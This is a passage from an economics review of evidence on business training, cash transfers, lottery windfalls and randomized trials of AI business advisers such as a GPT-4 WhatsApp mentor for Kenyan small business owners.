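Women did badly in the long run in Togo, but they did better in Kenya. In a trial there with 3,537 women, a course that combined business skills with lessons on gender raised profits by 15% and sales by 18% after three years. The researchers also varied which markets got the training, and found that the gains did not come at the expense of untrained women nearby. The trained women introduced new products, and total sales in their markets grew.

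Evidence on whether training helps stronger or weaker owners more is mixed, because few trials are large enough to compare the two groups. Simple rules seem to help weaker owners more. A four-hour course in Ecuador that taught rules of thumb raised profits by 8%, and women and people with low scores on cognitive tests gained most. Rules in courses like this include keeping business and household money in separate drawers and writing an IOU before moving any between them. But later trials of such rules found smaller effects or none.

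Open-ended advice more often helps owners who are already doing well. In a trial with 1,098 women who ran small firms in Peru, individual consulting did more for larger firms with better practices. Group sessions, at about half the cost, raised average profits as much as individual consulting, and weaker members could learn from the others. But in an incubator for disadvantaged founders in South Africa, good mentors helped most where founders had little knowledge or experience. The first trial of an AI adviser, with Kenyan owners, directly tests whether advice helps stronger or weaker owners more.

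### Starting a business

Nearly all of these gains went to people who already had a business. Training has more effect on whether people start one, but many of the new businesses don't leave their owners better off for long.

Business training programmes usually target young people. McKenzie and colleagues report that a course for final-year university students in Tunisia led more of them to start firms within a year, but the difference had disappeared after four years. In Kenya, a programme that gave young women training, equipment and a mentor raised the share who worked for themselves by about 10 percentage points for at least six years. Their incomes rose at first, but by the end they earned no more than the control group.

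A more demanding course did better. It ran for 12 weeks at universities in seven countries, mostly in Africa, and required students to start and run a very small business during the course. In trials with 6,257 students, the training raised self-employment by about 9 percentage points, from around 40%. Trained students' profits were no higher in the long run, but their total income was 10% higher after two years, partly because they were also more likely to have a job.

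A three-week course for 4,400 secondary school students in Uganda had the longest-lasting effects on earnings. Four years later, the trained students were 6 percentage points more likely to work for themselves and earned 30% more than untrained students. After nine years they were no more likely to own a business, but their businesses made 16% more profit.

These programmes provide little evidence on what a worker gives up by leaving a steady job, since most participants were young and few had one. The closest evidence comes from a programme in Brazilian secondary schools. Nine years after lessons on money and entrepreneurship, former students were more likely to own a registered microenterprise and less likely to hold a formal job.

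## Evidence from rich countries on wealth, cash and training

Most of the owners in the trials so far gave up little steady pay to run their businesses, but workers in rich countries usually have more to lose. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 low-income Americans. Employed people in the control group earned about $17 an hour and worked 36 hours a week in their main job, on average, which comes to nearly $32,000 a year. Of these workers, 63% also had paid holidays. A business would have to make a profit of about $2,650 a month to match the wage alone.

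On the other hand, many businesses in rich countries sell services that need little equipment, and workers there are more likely to already own a car or a laptop. A shortage of money might therefore stop fewer people from starting a business than in Sri Lanka or Nigeria, even though the business has to earn much more to be worth running.

### Wealth and starting a business

If people can borrow only in proportion to what they own, as Evans and Jovanovic assumed, richer households should start more businesses. But Hurst and Lusardi (2004) found that in the United States, the share of households starting a business hardly changed with wealth, except near the top, where it rose steeply. They concluded that borrowing limits do not stop most small businesses from starting. If so, startup costs weren't keeping many people out, and cutting them with AI wouldn't lead many more people to start businesses.

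A reply, *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship Revisited*, objects that this result mixes people who have lost a job with people who haven't. When it treats the two groups separately, entry generally rises with wealth in both. An invented example shows how a flat line can hide two rising ones:

| | Lost a job | Did not lose a job | All households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 poorer households | 40 of 400 start a business (10%) | 32 of 1,600 (2%) | 72 of 2,000 (3.6%) |
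| 2,000 richer households | 15 of 100 start a business (15%) | 57 of 1,900 (3%) | 72 of 2,000 (3.6%) |

Richer people are 50% more likely than poorer people to start a business, both among those who lost a job and among those who didn't. Richer and poorer households start businesses at the same overall rate only because job loss pushes people into business and is four times as common among poorer households.

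Even a clear link between wealth and starting a business wouldn't prove that a lack of money holds people back. Owning a business can make a household rich, and a well-off family may pass on contacts and know-how as well as cash. Economists have therefore looked for people who came into money for reasons unrelated to their business prospects.

### Money that arrives by luck

*Sticking it Out* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1994), an early study of inheritances, used estate tax returns to measure what people inherited. Larger inheritances made people substantially more likely to become entrepreneurs and led those who did to invest more capital in their businesses. But some heirs inherit the family firm along with the money, which would produce the same result even if nobody had trouble borrowing.

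Other economists used house prices, because owners can borrow against a home that has gained value. *Simulation of Public Cash Transfer Programs on US Entrepreneurs' Financing Constraint* (2024) summarises two such studies. Corradin and Popov (2015) found that people with more home equity were more likely to start a business, and Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2015) found that small businesses added more jobs where house prices had risen faster. But house prices tend to rise in places that are doing well, where a new business would also find more customers. And workers who rent get no equity from a housing boom, so these studies can't show what money would do for many of the poorest.

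A lottery prize avoids both problems. *Liquidity Constraints, Cash Windfalls, and Entrepreneurship* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2023) links Taiwan's records of lottery winners to its business register. It compares 2,789 households that had no business three years before winning more than about $50,000 with nearly 1.2 million that had won less than $500. The paper subtracts the change in business ownership after the win among small winners from the change among big winners. This removes any steady difference between the groups and the effect of anything, such as a recession, that affected both equally.

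A big win raised the chance of starting a business by 1.5 percentage points, more than doubling the usual rate of about 1.2%. The effect appeared immediately and lasted at least three years, so Huang and colleagues suspect that some winners already had a plan and lacked only the money. But it took about 67 big wins to produce one extra business owner, and most people who come into $50,000 don't start a business with it.

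d’Astous, Mikhed and colleagues (2025), in *The Opposing Effects of Wealth on Younger and Older Entrepreneurs*, matched lottery winners in a Canadian province to their tax records. Everyone in the data had won at least $1,000, so the comparison was between larger and smaller prizes. Larger prizes led winners aged 21 to 54 to own more businesses and made them more likely to leave wage work for the long term. Winners aged 55 to 64 did the opposite. They gave up incorporated businesses, the kind with more potential to grow, and those who kept theirs had lower sales and were less likely to employ anyone. For many older winners, the money seems to have paid for retirement.

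Among younger winners, the extra money did not increase the sales, profits or hiring of incorporated businesses, which are the more ambitious firms. It did raise profits from unincorporated businesses, which are often one person working alone. The money therefore helped younger people own a business and leave a job.

### Did the money remove an obstacle or buy independence?

Lottery winners may start businesses because they previously lacked the money to do so, or because they can now afford to do work they prefer. Hurst and Pugsley (2015), in *Wealth, Tastes, and Entrepreneurial Choice*, point out that running a business can be a normal good, something people buy more of as they get richer, like restaurant meals. Someone who hates having a boss might stay in a job that pays $30,000 a year, then win the lottery and open a bookshop that barely breaks even. The win would have led them to open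 the shop even if a bank had been willing to lend them the money all along.

The two explanations predict different patterns. If people couldn't borrow, the poorer winners should respond most, and the effect should stop growing once the prize covers what the business needs. The Taiwanese results fit the borrowing explanation well. Less wealthy households responded more strongly, as did people who won during a recession. The effect stopped growing at prizes of about $1 million, close to the average capital of an incorporated company in Taiwan. Only people who won more than that moved into industries that need a lot of capital, such as transport, or set up incorporated companies.

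Evidence from Spain points the same way. The Spanish Christmas Lottery spreads its prizes among thousands of households in the winning areas, and *How do Cash Windfalls Affect Entrepreneurship?* reports more start-ups and self-employment in those areas. The effects were strongest where credit was scarce and in industries that depend on outside finance. The new firms were also larger, more profitable and longer-lived, which would be surprising if winners had started businesses just for the lifestyle. However, the study compares regions, so some founders may have been responding to winners' spending in local shops instead of using their own prize money.

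*Stock Market Wealth and Entrepreneurship* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and colleagues, 2024) compared Norwegian households whose shares happened to rise in value with other households. The gains led more people to start firms, mostly in households with moderate financial wealth. For them, a 20% rise in wealth raised the chance of starting a firm by about 20%. This is reasonable evidence that money matters in the middle of the wealth distribution, but because the method relies on share prices, it provides little evidence about people who own no shares.

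Younger Canadians' incorporated firms fit Hurst and Pugsley's explanation better, since owners who had been short of capital would probably have used some of the prize to expand. Each explanation is probably right for some people. The Taiwanese evidence is the most relevant to low-wealth workers, and it suggests that money is an obstacle for a small minority. AI would save most low-wealth workers much less than $50,000, so its effect may well be smaller, though a business that needs only a website and a price list can also start with much less.

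### A thousand dollars a month

Vivalt and colleagues studied cash payments to the people whom supporters of AI most want to help. Two non-profit organisations recruited adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, whose household incomes averaged about $29,900. A lottery assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 to a control group that received $50 a month. Recipients could spend the money as they liked, and those in the first group received $34,200 more per person than the control group.

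The money made people think more about going into business. The share with a business idea was about 3 percentage points higher than the control group's 58%, and people who got the money rated their chance of starting a business within five years slightly higher. They were also willing to take a little more financial risk, both in what they said and in a gamble with real stakes. But the share who had ever started or helped start a business was 30% in both groups. The businesses people started were small, such as printing T-shirts or putting a vending machine in an apartment block.

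Vivalt and colleagues could not rule out an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points, so an effect as large as the one in Taiwan could have gone unnoticed. Their survey asked whether participants had ever started or helped start a business, which about 30% had already done when they enrolled. The effect grew over time and narrowly missed statistical significance in the third year. Cash has other benefits, but even if the true gain were 2.6 points, the programme would have spent about $1.3 million for each extra person who started or helped start a business.

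Part of the explanation is probably what recipients did with the money. They spent nearly all of it as it arrived, mostly on everyday goods and services, or used it to work less. By the researchers' preferred estimate, they ended the three years about $1,000 further in debt than the control group. They worked one to two hours less a week, mainly to have more leisure, and earned about $1,800 a year less. Somebody who needs $5,000 for equipment can buy it at once with a lottery prize, but with monthly payments has to save for months while also paying for rent and a car. Savings on startup costs from AI would help most people like this only if they came before the founder had to spend the money.

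OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024), its summary of its own study, reports more encouraging results for some groups. By the third year, 43% of Black recipients had ever started or helped start a business, compared with 34% of Black people in the control group. Among women, the shares were 36% and 31%. These groups may have more trouble getting credit, which would make cash more useful to them. But comparing many subgroups will produce some differences by chance, so a second trial would need to repeat these results before anyone relied on them.

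Recipients who started with lower incomes showed more interest in owning a business, but those with higher incomes were more likely to buy materials for one. OpenResearch suggests that people could act on their ideas when they could combine the payments with other resources. This pattern resembles the poverty trap in Hyderabad.

### Payments to people already working for themselves

In *Guaranteed Income to Grow Ann Arbor*, Seefeldt, Lopez and colleagues (2026) studied low- and moderate-income residents of Ann Arbor, Michigan, who were already gig workers or small business owners. They randomly chose 100 to receive $528 a month for two years, and paid another 100 people $25 a month to take part in the surveys. Common kinds of work included personal care, maintenance, the arts and food service.

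Most recipients spent the money on necessities. About 68% bought food with it, 60% bought household and personal care products, and 50% paid rent or a mortgage. After a year, Seefeldt and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in whether people could reliably afford food, housing or utilities. In each group, 58% to 61% of people worried about running out of food or had run out. With only 100 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The researchers have not yet reported whether the payments raised business income. They expect to publish a full report by the end of 2026, according to Shaw's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor*.

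Nineteen percent of recipients saved some of the money, and a few were preparing to invest in a business. Some said they had held back from building their businesses because they feared losing Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, or their food benefits. In the United States, a household can lose these benefits by earning slightly more. Neither cash nor AI removes this obstacle, and an owner who used an AI tool to earn another $300 a month could end up poorer.

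Landry's *Guaranteed Income Pilot Report* (2024) reviewed US pilots of this kind and concluded that short-term, untargeted cash cannot also serve aims such as promoting entrepreneurship. That is a fair reading of the evidence so far, but the evidence is of little use for judging large single payments to people with a plan and some experience, which are closer to what worked in Nigeria.

Larger sums have had clearer effects among existing business owners in the United States. *More Money, More Options?* (Cespedes, Huang and Parra) studied retailers who received a bonus for selling a winning jackpot ticket. The bonuses led owners to expand and to open new businesses, mostly outside retail, and many of the new businesses survived. Able owners who were short of money responded most.

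### Free training in the United States

Project GATE tested whether Americans who want to run a business mainly lack skills. It offered free training to people who wanted to start or improve a business. A lottery decided which of more than 4,000 applicants received the offer, and researchers followed both groups for five years.

*Behind the GATE Experiment* (Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) found that the training raised business ownership in the short run. The gain was clearest among people who had been unemployed when they applied, who were more likely to own a business six months later. It then faded, either because the untrained applicants caught up or because many of the extra businesses closed, as also seems to have happened after the university course in Tunisia. The study found no effect on business sales, earnings or the number of employees.

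The trial could also test the usual reasons for subsidising such courses. If people lack skill, the training should help applicants with little schooling or experience most. If they can't get credit, a course that helps them write a loan application should help people banks tend to reject. The Innovation Growth Lab's summary reports no strong or lasting effects for applicants with less education, less management experience or no background in a family business, and no significant effects for women or minorities.

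J-PAL's *Impacts of Subsidized Entrepreneurship Training in the United States* puts the cost of training at $1,321 a person, more than seven times the average for the standard course in poorer countries. That might have been justified for someone whose established business makes $30,000 a year in profit, since a 10% gain would cover it in about five months. But Project GATE produced no detectable gain in earnings, and most people who want to start a business have no profit to increase.

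Project GATE undermines the assumption that many unskilled Americans would build lasting businesses if someone taught them how, though an AI adviser might do better than a course.

### What owners earn and what they want

Many business owners in rich countries would make more money in a job. Hamilton (2000) compared American business owners with similar employees in a large federal survey and found that the median owner had lower total earnings over time. Pugsley (2011) found the same pattern among both new businesses and those at least ten years old, so slow first years can't fully explain it. Some owners still do extremely well. Part of the gap may come from underreporting, since owners can leave income out of their survey answers more easily than employees on a payroll. Owners may also differ from employees in ways that no survey measures.

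Some owners accept lower pay because they like the work. Hurst and Pugsley (2011), in *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, found that few people about to start a business planned to sell something new or to reach customers whom nobody else served, and most had little desire to grow. These prospective owners were tradespeople, shopkeepers, estate agents, lawyers and restaurant owners. Almost half gave reasons other than money for starting a business, such as flexible hours or being their own boss, according to Chicago Booth's *Many Entrepreneurs Don’t Need Subsidies*. The median respondent wanted the business to have a few employees at most.

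Cespedes and colleagues dispute the idea that small business owners don't want to grow, since the retailers in their study expanded once they had money. The two findings are compatible if most owners are content to stay small and a minority want to grow but lack the money.

Because some workers value independence, AI could also lead them to start businesses that pay less than their jobs. In the earlier example of the warehouse worker, AI raised the shop's yearly income to $19,400, still $600 less than the wage. If being the boss is worth more than $600 a year to that worker, they will open the shop and may be happier for it. But they will earn less, with no paid holidays and no employer to share the losses of a bad month.

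## AI as a business adviser

Project GATE's free course had no lasting effect on the Americans offered it, but an AI adviser, unlike a course that ends after a few days, can answer owners' questions as they arise. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran what they believe was the first randomized trial of generative AI with business owners in a developing country. They gave small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser and tracked their revenue and profits. On average the adviser made little difference, but weaker businesses did worse with it and stronger ones probably did better.

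### The Kenyan trial

In May 2023, the researchers and the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation, began advertising a short paid survey on Facebook. The advertisement did not mention AI, so it was less likely to attract people who were especially keen on AI. Respondents had to complete three surveys over the next few months, and the researchers dropped anyone who failed basic attention checks or did not own a business, which left 640 owners.

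The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for one year. About two thirds of owners were men. The most common businesses were food sellers (27%), clothes sellers (21%) and farms (19%). Average profit was about 19,600 Kenyan shillings (roughly $120) a month, though the bottom 5% made less than about $15 and the top 5% more than about $340.

A lottery gave 322 of the owners free use of an adviser on WhatsApp, the messaging app that nearly 90% of Kenyans use. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The researchers spent several months writing its instructions with help from Kenyan owners. It was instructed to act as a mentor to entrepreneurs with limited resources, avoid costly or high-tech ideas, and answer each question with three to five suggestions. Owners could type a number to get more detail on a suggestion. A five-minute introduction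 encouraged owners to describe their business in detail, warned them that the advice could be wrong or unhelpful, and asked them to think carefully about what to act on.

The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. People who have received help sometimes report better results to please the researchers, and giving both groups something should make this about equally likely in each. The researchers chose the guides because earlier trials had found that hardly anyone reads such guides. Only one owner in the whole trial later mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business.

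Over the next two months, the researchers surveyed everyone four more times and combined weekly revenue, monthly revenue, weekly profit and monthly profit into one index. They measured each in standard deviations from the control group's mean. For monthly profit, that mean was about 25,700 shillings and the standard deviation about 27,900, so an owner who made 39,700 shillings would score about 0.5 on that measure. The researchers also capped the top 1% of values so that a few very large figures could not distort the result.

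### A small average and two opposite effects

Before the lottery, the researchers publicly registered a plan to compare owners whose earlier results were below the median with those with results above it. The table shows the estimates from the 2024 draft.

| Owners | Effect of the adviser (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
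| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | Up 3% to 4% |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Down 8% to 10% |
| Stronger half | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | Up 15% |

The average effect could easily be zero, and the estimate was −0.01 when the researchers capped the top 5% of values instead of the top 1%. But the interval in the table runs from a loss of about 4% or 5% to a gain of between 10% and 14%, so the trial could also have missed a benefit as large as that of ordinary business training. By the rule of thumb from the training trials, a trial with a single survey would need about 1,900 owners in each group to detect a 10% rise in monthly profit. This trial had about 320 in each, though repeated surveys made up for some of the shortfall.

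The evidence for the loss among weaker owners is stronger than the evidence for the gain among stronger ones. If the adviser had no effect, luck would produce a loss this large less than once in 100 trials, and a gain as large as the one in the stronger half about seven times in 100. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Otis and colleagues put these chances at about 2 in 100 and 9 in 100. Strong businesses' profits vary a great deal, so any effect on them is harder to measure precisely. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (*Management Science*), reports that weaker owners did nearly 10% worse, but only that stronger ones "may have benefited" by over 15%. The gap between the two groups was 0.27 standard deviations in the draft and a little over 0.20 in the published version.

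The researchers compared weak businesses that had the adviser with equally weak ones that didn't, so the tendency of weak businesses to recover and strong ones to slip back can't explain the result. A few extreme cases didn't produce it either, because the whole distribution of results moved down for the weaker half and up for the stronger half with the adviser. In a revised draft, Otis and colleagues also had an algorithm search for the owners who gained and lost the most, much as other researchers had done with larger loans in Egypt. The half with the lower predicted effects lost 0.27 standard deviations and the other half gained 0.35. Owners with strong earlier results were far more common in the half that gained. Neither gender nor previous use of ChatGPT made a clear difference.

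In most earlier experiments, generative AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. Those experiments gave people a defined task, such as writing a press release or answering a customer, and people could often use the AI's text with few changes. A Kenyan business owner had to decide what to ask, which suggestion to follow and how to carry it out. In Althoff and Reichardt's terms, AI simplified the press officer's writing task but left running a shop about as hard as before.

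### What the owners asked

Of the 322 owners with the adviser, 275 used it at least once, and they sent 4,810 messages in all. The typical user asked roughly one business question a week. The average owner received about 24 suggestions during the trial, and the most common was some form of community engagement.

Around a fifth of the business questions were about new ventures, such as opening a photocopying shop. Others were about pests in maize, customers who didn't pay for coffee they had bought on credit, and hotel items that kept disappearing. Some owners asked about topics unrelated to business, such as how to quit smoking.

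In one of two conversations the researchers published at length, a milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did and was losing customers. The adviser suggested smaller portions, bulk discounts and loyalty points. When the seller asked what else to stock, it suggested other dairy products. The seller tried them but couldn't find a reliable supplier, and customers didn't like the yogurt. The adviser then proposed making cheese. Six of the seller's ten messages were a single digit asking for more detail on an option.

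The other conversation was with the owner of a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, who was in the stronger half. The adviser suggested unusual dishes, a loyalty scheme and sponsoring local events. The owner objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make, that higher prices would drive away customers on low incomes, and that community events cost money too. The adviser then suggested cheaper versions, such as paper punch cards and smaller portions, and later suggested testing new dishes gradually and asking regular customers what they thought.

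These two people, out of 275, are too few to show that strong owners argue with the adviser while weak ones accept whatever it suggests. Across the whole trial, the stronger and weaker halves of owners typed numbers to ask for more detail about equally often.

### Why the weaker owners lost

In their first draft, Otis and colleagues thought that the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. Weaker and stronger owners had asked about the same number of questions, of similar length and quality, so the researchers measured whether each question was closer to one from a business in serious trouble or to one from a business with few problems. They did this with word embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

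One of the most desperate questions came from the owner of a shoe shop facing bankruptcy because of low demand. One of the least desperate came from an owner with 20,000 shillings to spend on opening a food business in a new location. Stronger owners' questions were about 0.22 standard deviations less desperate, but the interval ran from −0.47 to 0.04, so the evidence was weak. The theory also had a gap, because useless advice about an impossible problem should leave an owner no worse off than someone with an unread guide. The researchers responded that many of the suggestions cost money to carry out.

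The researchers changed their minds in the revised draft, after comparing the content of the conversations more closely. They trained an algorithm to guess from an owner's questions whether the owner belonged to the stronger or the weaker half. It was right 49% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the larger group. It did no better with the adviser's answers. This suggests that both halves asked similar questions and received similar advice.

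Stronger and weaker owners used the advice differently. Both groups seem to have acted on it, since words from the adviser's answers tended to turn up when owners described changes to their business in later surveys. But stronger owners described more specific changes. One rented out gaming accessories in a cybercafé, and another brought in a popular new detergent at a car wash and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. Others found ways to keep the power on during blackouts. Among weaker owners, those with the adviser were about 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention discounts or advertising. Price cuts and advertisements lose money unless they bring in enough extra sales, so the researchers concluded that weaker owners had picked generic advice that did not suit their business.

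This explanation fits the evidence better than the first, but weaker owners with the adviser used discounts and advertising only about as often as stronger owners did on their own. In Otis and colleagues' final figures, the adviser raised the share of weaker owners who mentioned these tactics from 41% to about 53%, compared with 55% of stronger owners without the adviser. Discounts may work for a busy shop and fail for a quiet one, or the weaker owners may have carried them out badly. The researchers did not assign advice at random, so they can't show that discounts caused the losses. They describe this part of the work as exploratory, and they don't know whether weaker owners could learn to choose better.

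The researchers also found no other cause in the surveys. As planned, they checked whether the adviser changed bookkeeping and other management practices, use of time, use of technology, innovation or access to information, and found no consistent pattern in any of them.

### What a better model would change

Whether newer AI would help weaker owners more depends on which of the two explanations is right. If they were asking about problems that advice can't solve, a more capable model won't help them much. A shoe shop with no customers may need a different location, and a farm in a drought needs water. The most useful advice for such an owner might be not to spend more, or even to close. The old trials of grants and loans would then be a better guide to what these owners need.

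If the weaker owners were choosing badly from a mixed set of suggestions, the effect of a better model depends on what improves. Suppose a good suggestion raises an owner's profit by G percent, a bad one lowers it by L percent, and the owner picks a good one with probability p. The expected change in profit is

pG − (1 − p)L

The table compares two owners using a hypothetical adviser whose good suggestions add 20% and whose bad ones subtract 10%. One owner picks a good suggestion 80% of the time, and the other does so 10% of the time.

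| Adviser | Picks well 80% of the time | Picks well 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Up 14% | Down 7% |
| Good suggestions add 30% | Up 22% | Down 6% |
| Bad suggestions cost only 5% | Up 15% | Down 2.5% |

A model with more brilliant ideas mostly helps the owner who can recognise them, while one that gives less bad advice mostly helps the weaker owner. Neither change makes the weaker owner better off with the adviser than without it. In this example, an owner gains from the original adviser only by picking well more than a third of the time. That break-even point is L ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain from a good pick and L is the loss from a bad one. Agrawal and colleagues' theory similarly predicts that cheap AI raises the value of judgement.

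A better adviser might also suggest one thing that fits the business, instead of leaving the owner to choose from five. It would need to know a lot about the business to do that. In Kenya, GPT-4 had instructions to learn about an owner's needs before giving advice, but in both published conversations its reply to the first question contained five suggestions and no questions. Newer models could probably do better, and this would be fairly easy to test.

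### How far the Kenyan result reaches

GPT-4 is now a very old model, and current ones are far more capable, so the size of these effects may well be different today. There is less reason to think the gap between strong and weak owners has closed, since it seems to have come from what people did with the advice.

The Kenyan AI trial's follow-up was also short, at two months. A new product may need longer than that to pay off, in which case the trial understates the benefits. Or the benefits may fade, as they seem to have done after Mehmood's text-message course.

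The control group may have had some AI too. The adviser answered only people on the researchers' list, but 38% of the control group had been using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial. The comparison is therefore partly between a tailored adviser with regular reminders and an ordinary chatbot. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool. This contradicts a table in the researchers' appendix, where 36% of all owners were weekly users. The table is more likely to be right because it comes directly from the survey.

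The owners also differed from the workers Cuban and others have in mind. All of them already had a business, and about half had finished college. A low-wealth worker opening a first business has no earlier profits to show which half they would resemble. If what matters is knowing which ideas suit a business, inexperienced people seem more likely to resemble the weaker half. But some of the weaker owners may have lacked money or a good location more than judgement, and a newcomer who has not yet chosen a location or a trade might get more out of advice. The trial doesn't show how the new ventures that owners asked about turned out.

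The best argument for continuing to work on such advisers is their low cost. David Holtz, one of the researchers, estimates in a Columbia Business School article that the adviser, once built, costs a few dollars per person to provide. If stronger owners gained 15%, they did as well as people on the best training programmes for a tiny fraction of the price. But bad advice can also reduce an owner's income, and for someone who earns $60 a month, losing a tenth of it means losing $6 every month.

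### Helping people sift the advice

Holtz thinks the Kenyan adviser is "just a few tweaks away" from helping the great majority of people, and suggests that human coaches could help owners judge its advice. In an article for managers, the researchers propose giving the AI an owner's accounts, adding checklists for decisions, and warning people about tactics that reduce their profit margins. They expect most people to get more out of AI on narrow jobs, such as summarising documents, until AI advisers know more about the businesses they serve. These ideas are sensible, but the Kenyan trial tested none of them except a general warning that the adviser could be wrong, and weaker owners lost money despite it.

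In an early study of guided AI advice, *Business Model Design Support System Using Generative AI*, Watanabe and Uchihira (2025) built a tool that draws on a database of business cases and leads users through a set of prompts. In their experiment, it helped people who were new to business models and to AI, while experts did fine with an ordinary chatbot. If this held for shopkeepers, a free chatbot without such guidance would be the wrong design for those who most need help. But the experiment only covered designing a business model, and a good design may not lead to a profit.

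Another approach is to check the output in a group. Zhao and colleagues work with entrepreneurs in Maryland who have few resources and very uneven digital skills, and who are much closer to low-wealth workers in rich countries than the Kenyan graduates are. Their tool, BizChat, writes business plans. A wrong price or an invented product in a plan can lose the owner a loan, so in *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), the tool linked each claim in the plan to what the owner had told it. Fourteen people at workshops then checked their plans alone, in pairs and as a group. This might catch made-up facts, because owners know their own prices, but it would be less likely to catch a bad strategy, which can match everything the owner said and still lose money. With so few people and no data on their businesses, the study shows at most that such workshops are feasible.

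Training may also help people use AI better. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject on their own with either AI or traditional materials. AI improved performance on average, but some people gained much more than others. Skill in working with AI predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. That is encouraging if the skill is easy to teach. In Kenya, though, regular ChatGPT users gained no more than other owners, perhaps because using a chatbot often is different from using it well. Business advice is also usually harder to check than answers in a technical subject. If sales fall after a price cut, a shopkeeper may never learn whether the cut was a mistake or sales would have fallen anyway.

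AI training for businesses has had one promising result. Marsheck reports that in ongoing research in the Czech Republic, profits grew at small and mid-sized firms whose workers learned to use AI in areas such as marketing and finance, compared with similar firms. Unlike a solo owner, firms like these have staff to train and can give the AI's work to whoever is best placed to check it.

### A chatbot and $1,000 in rural Rwanda

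The poorest people may have trouble reaching an AI adviser at all. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) estimates that 2.2 billion people are offline and that low-income countries account for under 1% of ChatGPT use.

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, was already making one-off payments of about $1,000 in rural Rwanda when it gave 832 recipients a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. According to GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts*, recipients sent an average of about 25 messages each between November 2025 and April 2026. They asked for business advice and help planning how to spend the money, but also about sick children, market prices and conflicts with a spouse. Many wrote late at night, after farm work and once their children were asleep, when training sessions and coaching visits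 aren't available.

The chatbot had three main problems. It often used poor Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Voice messages, which suit people who read little, were slow and unreliable. The chatbot also had far more information about Kigali, the capital, than about the villages where recipients lived, so its answers about local markets and services were worst where people had the fewest other sources. Kenyan business owners had to work out which of GPT-4's generic suggestions suited them, and a Rwandan farmer would have to do even more of this.

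The pilot did not measure any economic effects. One recipient reported investing $300 in a farm and raising profits from $5 to $30 a week, but a reader of the report doubted that a small farm there could make that much, except perhaps at harvest. Even if the figure is right, the $300 alone could explain the increase. The reader also asked another chatbot which business brings quick profits, and it suggested poultry, with startup costs of 1 to 2.5 million Rwandan francs. That could use up a whole transfer, and a recipient could lose the money if the birds died for lack of good housing or disease treatment. GiveDirectly replied that it had tested questions of this kind and that its chatbot directs people with risky questions to a call centre.

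Another reader asked whether recipients would rather have the money that a better chatbot would cost. GiveDirectly plans to test which instructions make the chatbot most useful, then compare cash alone with cash plus the chatbot. It has started a similar pilot in Malawi. The comparison would be especially valuable because cash plus a chatbot addresses two barriers together, lack of money and lack of advice. An owner with $1,000 can afford to act on the chatbot's advice, but can also lose much more if that advice is bad.

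### Advice by phone call in Tanzania

*The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) describes a trial in Tanzania of an AI assistant that does not require a smartphone. Participants dial a toll-free number and speak to the assistant in Kiswahili, and it answers aloud. The researchers recruited 3,000 people who already used the phone service, including some who only hoped to start a business, and randomly assigned 750 to each of four groups. One group could make five free calls a month to the assistant for six months, another got five recorded lessons on borrowing and mobile payments, a third got both, and the control group got neither.

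The trial should give good evidence on whether people with ordinary phones keep asking an AI for advice and whether they feel less alone with business problems, but weaker evidence on earnings. Its main outcomes are borrowing, financial knowledge, confidence and access to advice, and the researchers treat weekly income as exploratory because the period is short. They aim to interview about 300 people in each group, enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.23 standard deviations. Detecting an effect as small as the Kenyan average of 0.05 would take about 6,400 people in each group.

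Far fewer people in the group with both kinds of help reached the assistant because of its place in the phone menu, so the main comparison is between the assistant alone and no help. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Leveraging Voice-Based Digital Learning and Generative AI to Enhance Financial Literacy* gives 2027 as the date for results.

### Trials still under way

Several newer trials will measure sales and profits. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes one with 332 small business owners in Kampala. In November 2025, half of them received an AI mentor that focuses on understanding customers and increasing demand. They keep it for a year, and the project runs to the end of 2027, so it should show whether owners continue to use the mentor. The trial is small, with 166 owners in each group, so a single survey could reliably detect only effects of about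 0.31 standard deviations or more. That threshold is larger than the gain among the stronger Kenyan owners.

A World Bank team is testing whether AI advice works better when a business has good records. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to assign each of 600 unregistered firms an AI assistant, business management software, both or neither. If the firms with both do much better than those with the assistant alone, part of the trouble in Kenya may have been that GPT-4 had only the information owners typed. That result would also support Björkegren's worry about advising shops that keep no records. The last survey is in 2027.

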